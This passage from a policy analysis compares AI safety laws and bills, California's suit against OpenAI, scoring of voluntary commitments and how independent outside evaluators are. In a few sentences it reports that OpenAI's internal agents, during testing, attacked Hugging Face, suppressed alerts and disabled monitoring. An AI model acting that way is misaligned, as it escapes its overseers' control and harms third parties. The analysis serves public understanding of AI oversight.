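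Both problems are real, but neither justifies letting the companies control access. Governments can phase in an audit duty as auditors become available. Khan also questions whether the United States needs a private auditing industry, since government staff could examine roughly five frontier laboratories themselves. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million, so five audits would take at least a third of the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sexton wants Congress to raise that budget to at least $100 million a year.

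### The developer that refuses

A law also binds companies that would refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and these may be the least careful ones. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU's code of practice but was still bound by the AI Act.

The usual reply is that a law also has gaps, because it stops at the border. A strict national law could handicap the developers that obey it while others carry on elsewhere. Legislators can partly address this by regulating access to their market. The EU's Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based. Separately, 21 countries have backed a statement on mandatory testing. But regulating market access gives a government little control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, and the attacks of summer 2026 came from internal testing.

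### What the laws require

The table compares three American state laws and the EU's AI Act with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress had not passed by early December 2026. The bill's details come from the version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
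|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
| What they must test | Systemic risks, including through attempts to make the model misbehave | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own thresholds | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own thresholds | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own thresholds | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own thresholds |
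| Who tests | The company; outside evaluators under the code; the Commission if it chooses | The company, which must describe its use of outsiders | The company, which must describe its use of outsiders | The company, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | The company, a yearly outside auditor and, for the biggest, a licensed verifier |
| What the public sees | Summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where necessary | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus redacted audit and verification reports |
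| Who can stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
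| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits January 2028 | Main duties a year after enactment |

Only the EU has set red lines in law, and these limit how AI is used. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The Act does not set a level of ability at which a developer must stop. California and New York require large developers to write a safety policy and follow it. Illinois requires this too, along with an outside check on compliance.

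### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the supplier must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply regardless of what the company has promised, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

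The code of practice fills in much of the detail. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. They must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. They are also exempt if they look early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

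The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering poor terms and then reporting that no one had applied. A developer may also decline to sign the code, so Europe's clearest requirement for an outside check applies only to companies that choose to accept it. The Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, including models from developers that did not sign.

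The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. For companies with turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million.

The American penalties look small by comparison. The company in the earlier example would lose $300 million by waiting four weeks to release a model. A single $1 million fine under California's law would be one three-hundredth of what it gained by breaking the rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting those four weeks would cost up to $28 million. Only the penalty for defying an emergency order, which would reach $280 million over the same period, comes close to cancelling the gain. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may deter companies more than any of these fines except Europe's.

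### California and New York: keeping your own policy

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about the catastrophic risks of its models. Both rules strengthen promises that would otherwise depend on the developer's goodwill.

The weakness is that each company writes the promises it must keep. Suppose one developer promises to test for biological risks every week, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both skip a week, only the first has broken the law. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab's critique of New York's similar rule, argues that this arrangement rewards frameworks that are easy to comply with over those that reduce risk. New York's requirement on outside assessment has the same problem. A developer must describe how it uses third parties, but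 it complies with the Act whether the evaluators it hires are rigorous or careless.

A law like California's SB 53 also lets a company drop a red line by changing its framework. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge. The publication rule does make it harder to weaken a commitment unnoticed, and researchers can compare companies' frameworks, so vagueness does some harm to a developer's reputation.

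### Illinois: an outsider checks

According to the law firm Cooley, the Illinois audit rule requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, identify material departures from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

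Illinois's law improves on those of California and New York because someone other than the company will compare its conduct with its framework. But a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. Schwab distinguishes four things an outsider might check: whether the company follows its framework, whether its measurements of the model are accurate, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois clearly requires the first. Schwab thinks the last is probably the most important, though she admits that no authoritative standard for it exists.

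Cooley warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies to the audit process. Some companies may therefore route sensitive discussions through their lawyers. If they do, state officials will need to make sure auditors can still see what they need.

### Co-regulation

Any detailed legal standard for safe AI will soon be out of date. Co-regulation is meant to avoid this by leaving the technical detail to private bodies under government oversight.

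California legislators have considered two bills on third-party evaluation of AI. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law required, and would have let the public report misconduct to the agency. It would not have obliged any AI company to hire an auditor. The state may return to the subject, since an expert group there was due to report in November 2026.

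Demis Hassabis's model for an AI standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. The model works largely because the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to the authority. Without a similar law, an AI body would be another voluntary scheme, and a developer that disliked an inspection could leave.

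The FRONTIER Act uses licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that lawmakers should set one public standard and let verifiers compete to find better ways of checking whether developers meet it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. Competition may well improve testing methods, but because developers would choose their verifiers, it could also reward leniency. That risk is greater if developers also pay the verifiers.

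SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few small organisations would risk assessing a frontier model without some protection, but with this much, the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

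### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a large enough model would have to publish a report when it releases the model and notify the government of serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the audit's result. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

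This last duty goes further than any of the state laws. Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a company monitors its internal AI agents badly. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. By 15 March the company would have to tell the verifier how it planned to fix the problem, and the verifier would have a week to judge whether the plan was good enough. By 31 March the company would have to send that judgement to the government and publish a redacted version of the original report.

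The company might still do very little about the verifier's advice. The bill's July text does not directly penalise a developer for rejecting it, although officials could write regulations requiring corrective action in some circumstances. The bill's main power to intervene applies only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

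Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing before the department, but courts could review only constitutional claims until the secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. The FRONTIER Act's process is faster, which could matter a great deal during a cyberattack, but it would let an official stop a company's main product for up to six weeks on a preliminary judgement.

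The bill would also restrain the government, which may be its most attractive feature to developers that dislike regulation. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If that had been the law in June 2026, the administration could not have used export controls on this ground to take Fable 5 offline. It would have had to give written reasons, offer a hearing and meet deadlines.

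The bill does not set a red line, which would hold regardless of a model's benefits. It defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could meet the standard and still be quite dangerous if its expected benefits were large enough. The emergency power is closer to a red line because it applies at a stated level of danger, but the secretary "may" use it and is not required to.

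### Tests before release

Sexton thinks the bill leaves out the most important decision, which is whether a model should be released at all. He would require a review of that question before release, and developers could not sell a model that failed. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the review. CAISI can handle classified information more easily, but Sexton worries that it might work too slowly and that the White House could interfere. Private verifiers might be quicker and harder for politicians to control, but they could end up approving whatever the companies that pay them submit.

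He wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. He also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models before everyone else. This answers part of the complaint that vetting keeps useful tools from people who need them, because power companies, for example, could repair their software during the review.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a weaker version, which Khan analysed clause by clause. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

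Khan concludes that this "mandatory" testing would be close to advisory. The deadline troubles her most, because the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. If three companies finished models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only two, the third model would be released untested. She suggests a time-limited extension when the agency is late, which would still protect developers from an endless wait. Publishing the findings would put some pressure on companies, and with GPT-5.5 it would at least have shown the public whether the final safeguards worked. But when a danger is serious enough to justify a red line, a test that cannot stop a release still leaves the decision with the developer.

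Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic suggested a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. Both companies want federal testing, but they disagree about who should make the final decision on release.

### State laws and the new Congress

OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework was in place. Khan warns that this could cause problems if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was ready. The July text of the FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If courts decided that "new" covered existing laws, California's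 framework rule could lapse well before its federal replacement took effect.

On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, published a summary of revisions that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revisions would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fill much of the gap that Fathom identified. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

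Industry groups are unlikely to welcome a federal minimum, because it would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state rules they dislike. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for one national standard, while Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum would also leave courts to decide which of two laws is "more protective", which will not always be obvious.

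The bill has little time left in its current form. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Kern expects they could push for stronger safeguards.

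Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, already wants much more. She has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. This would be full licensing, and requiring Congress to vote on individual companies would invite the political favouritism that Sexton wants to avoid.

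### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

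Bonta relies on laws that apply to any business. He accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, a very old legal concept covering activities that endanger the community. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards it has produced since the attack.

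If Bonta wins, he will have shown that a state can punish dangerous testing without a special AI law, which would support those who prefer liability to regulation. But lawsuits can be slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts also act after the harm, and a judge would have to work out what safe testing requires without a legal standard to apply.

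The suit may also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but other developers will notice that the failures OpenAI published were quoted in court. This risk is one of the better arguments for making incident reports compulsory, since developers could no longer protect themselves by keeping quiet.

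Suits like this might survive even if Congress overrode state AI laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets states keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers, which normally include bans on deceptive practices and public nuisances. OpenAI could still argue that a court order specifying how it must test its models amounts to a new state rule on AI development.

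## Whether developers have kept their voluntary commitments

California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Researchers have been asking more broadly since 2023 whether AI companies keep their promises. Their answers depend heavily on which promises they check and what evidence they accept.

### The White House commitments, scored

The most detailed scoring covers the eight promises that companies made to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed 16 companies, of which seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording as far as possible. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights,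 has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that figure is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%.)

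These scores reflect what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without saying so and score nothing for them. Companies have the best excuse for not disclosing how they secure model weights, since describing their defences may help a thief. Several of the 11 companies also had few weights to protect because they largely do not develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main ones.

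The scoring was generous in other places. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half made no models that produce either, so they earned most of those points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to just under 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

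The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

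### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their overall safety practices, including how well they have kept earlier promises. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weigh the indicators as they liked.

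Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The reviewers' most serious charge was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached a red line. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge in February. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is plausible because other developers had copied Anthropic's framework and could copy its exceptions too.

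The four changes vary in seriousness. OpenAI still has its rule to halt development at the Critical level, and its exception for competitors is conditional. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes further than the frameworks justify. xAI's framework comes closest to his description, since it allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few months later.

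The Institute also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement calling for that ban. A company that refuses disagrees with the Institute but has not broken a promise by doing so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI.

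This means the letter grades are expert opinion, though anyone can still confirm the changes to the frameworks by comparing versions. The Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out why a company got a C instead of a B. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with reasons, so a company that thinks it deserved another point can identify the exact score it disputes.

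Mistral was the only company whose reply Axios quoted. It said that the Index penalises developers that publish their model weights, because those developers' customers choose the safety controls that suit them. It added that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. The complaint about the Index is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

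### The frameworks promised in Seoul

That promise is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The table shows where the nine companies in the Index stood in June 2026. The reports of progress come largely from the companies themselves.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | B- |
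| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F |

Mistral and Z.ai had therefore missed the deadline by 16 months. These are the clearest broken promises on record, because the companies committed to a specific action by a specific date and anyone can check that they did not take it. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six.

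SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the quality of twelve published frameworks in 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's headings for its own grades. SaferAI's scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

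Such low scores mostly do not show that companies broke their commitments, because the Seoul text let them decide what to put in their frameworks. Under the text, however, outsiders or staff should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The Index's reviewers complained that thresholds were still rarely quantitative and that it was often unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Several companies have therefore published the framework they promised without making such assessments fully possible.

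### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A 2025 dispute over a Google model shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, calling it its most intelligent model, and within days anyone could use it for free. But Google had not published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In early April, a Google executive said that the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model was generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added more detail later that month.

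On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They objected to the delay and wanted the company to be clearer about which outsiders had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, with the UK's AI Security Institute among the outside testers.

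Google had made two relevant promises. In its 2023 White House commitment, it agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. The September 2023 version of that commitment covers any model more powerful than the company's current best, and Google's own advertising described Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model. But the commitment sets no deadline for the reports and does not specify whether an experimental version counts as a public release. Hersey reported that campaigners were particularly worried about the experimental label, which they saw as a new way for Google to release models without meeting its commitments.

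The Seoul text is looser still. Under it, companies agree to disclose publicly how they carry out their commitments, except for sensitive commercial information, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess risks. It does not mention model cards or release dates.

Google could say that it had kept to the text of the promise by publishing a report and using outside testers. The parliamentarians could argue that the promise was meant to get safety reports to people before they start using a model. I would side with the parliamentarians on that purpose, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability from political science: outsiders can see what an organisation did, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. The public saw Google's safety information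 late, and Google chose to explain itself to its critics when it could have ignored them. It faced no consequences beyond bad publicity.

More precise wording would have prevented most of the argument. A company could promise to publish its report by the day any member of the public can use the model, whatever it calls the release. California's SB 53 now comes close by requiring a report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model. But the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company could still try to argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

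Readers can disagree about whether a developer kept a commitment, so Google's critics were not necessarily unusually strict. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments used the same documents and questions, but their first answers differed in 117 of 480 cases, about one in four.

### What companies did before any law required it

Companies have nevertheless adopted several safety practices that no American law required at the time. Safety frameworks are the best example, because their timing suggests that the pledge made a difference. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks, and xAI published a draft, in the days before the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul. California did not require such a document until January 2026, by which time twelve companies had one.

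The evidence on system cards, which are longer versions of model cards, is weaker. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House pledge, so the pledge did not start the practice. The pledge may still have helped make it normal. By 2025, a three-week delay in publication drew newspaper stories and a letter from 60 parliamentarians, a reaction that would have been unlikely a few years earlier.

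Testing by government institutes also spread through voluntary agreements. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda allowing the US institute to test their models. A year later, Hersey found that both companies and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with official testers in the United States and Britain, although no rule required it. The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 showed that this testing has been useful.

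Commitments to share information are harder to judge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had successfully shared such information. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported. The agreement may be working well, but the public cannot verify this.

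### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

It would be easier to tell whether pledges change behaviour if some similar companies had signed and others had not. Researchers could make roughly that comparison in the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles that members had to accept, but with no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

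Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of the programme in 2000. They compared members with non-members among roughly 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions figures that federal law required plants to report. Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business when they joined, and they cleaned up more slowly than non-members afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

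Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. But in a companion study they found that membership cut accidents by more than half. One plausible reason is that accidents damage the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while neighbours breathe most of the emissions.

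The most useful lesson for AI from that contrast is probably that a company is more likely to keep a promise if breaking it would hurt the company itself. The White House scores fit this pattern. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but half did nothing visible to reward outsiders who find flaws. The pattern also suggests that AI developers will protect their model weights from theft more reliably than they will protect the public from their experiments.

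The figures from the chemical industry cannot be applied to AI developers. Chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members on the same measure. There is no equivalent measure for AI developers, and the harms that matter most are rare events that a company could avoid for years by luck. There are also too few non-signatories for a useful comparison. In the Index, only DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed the Seoul commitments, and they also differ from the American signatories in their resources and the laws they operate under. The chemical programme attracted the more polluting firms, but the first companies to sign the White House commitments seem to have been the more careful ones, which would make the commitments look effective even if they changed nothing.

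The chemical industry's association eventually made outside certification a condition of membership. AI companies began to accept outside checks much sooner, within about three years of their first joint pledge.

### Broken promises, rewritten promises and weak promises

People who say that AI companies do not keep their commitments may mean that a company broke a promise, rewrote one, or never promised much, and each of these complaints calls for a different remedy.

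Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish their frameworks but did not. Broken promises are the easiest failure to deal with, because an outsider can compare what the company said with what it did, and a law can impose a penalty. There is less evidence of clear breaches than critics sometimes imply, partly because few commitments are precise enough to breach. For example, whether OpenAI has kept its promise to give evaluators employee-level access depends on how its November agreements work in practice.

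Anthropic rewrote a promise in February 2026, and the Index's reviewers think Google DeepMind and Meta have also rewritten promises. Rewriting a promise may be the failure that matters most for red lines, and checking compliance does little to prevent it. Anthropic's new policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. A company could remove a limit in spring and still pass such a review in summer. To rule this out, the company would have to give up some control over the policy's text.

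Scorers generally start from what a company has promised, so a company that promises too little is the hardest to catch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities, so it had no such rule of its own to break, although California law already required it to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". The White House commitments covered making products safe before public release, so this probably broke no promise, even though internal use carries risks of its own. The Astra threshold had a similar gap, since OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model before it built one.

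Scoring companies on whether they kept their promises can even reward this kind of caution. If the White House had asked companies only to report what their models can do, all 16 would have scored 100%.

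## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they examine

Anyone can score a company's published documents without its permission, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. An evaluator who wants to read internal logs or question staff has to ask the company, which can refuse or attach conditions, so evaluators with more access are usually more dependent on the company.

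### How a company can influence its evaluator

A company has some influence over an evaluation if it chooses the evaluator, pays for the work, controls access, approves the text or can end the arrangement. Even without bribes or threats, it can choose an evaluator whose methods rarely find problems, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may leave out a criticism that is hard to prove.

Many contracts forbid fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor can still lose income if harsh reports make the company less likely to renew. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and the company renews the contract each year with probability r. The expected number of further audits is r + r² + r³ + …, or r/(1 − r). If r is 90%, the auditor can expect nine more audits. If a reputation for harsh reports lowers r to 50%, it can expect only one, which costs it $8 million in expected fees.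 An unpaid evaluator has a similar problem, because it still needs the company to give it access next year.

A company that is legally required to have an audit can still influence its auditor in most of these ways if it does the hiring. Under Illinois's law, for example, a developer must publish a redacted audit report, so it cannot withhold the findings completely. But it can still choose and pay the auditor, and hire a different one the following year.

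Financial auditing shows how much an evaluator's independence can matter. American law had required outside audits of listed companies for decades when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board.

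### The promises of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that the evaluators Anthropic planned to embed should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to be embedded in AI companies. They had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught them.

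On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic would be paying its evaluator even though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

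Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. In December 2025, it had announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day as the Accenture announcement, would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. However, Accenture is big enough to survive losing a client, which a small non-profit may not be.

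### The argument over editorial control

By early October, companies and evaluators were arguing about what the September promises meant. The Indian Express carried a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

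The fear is reasonable, but both measures would make evaluators less independent. Staff are likely to say less with a minder in the room, and an evaluator that cannot work anywhere else has more to lose by annoying the one company that admitted it.

Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports and said that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

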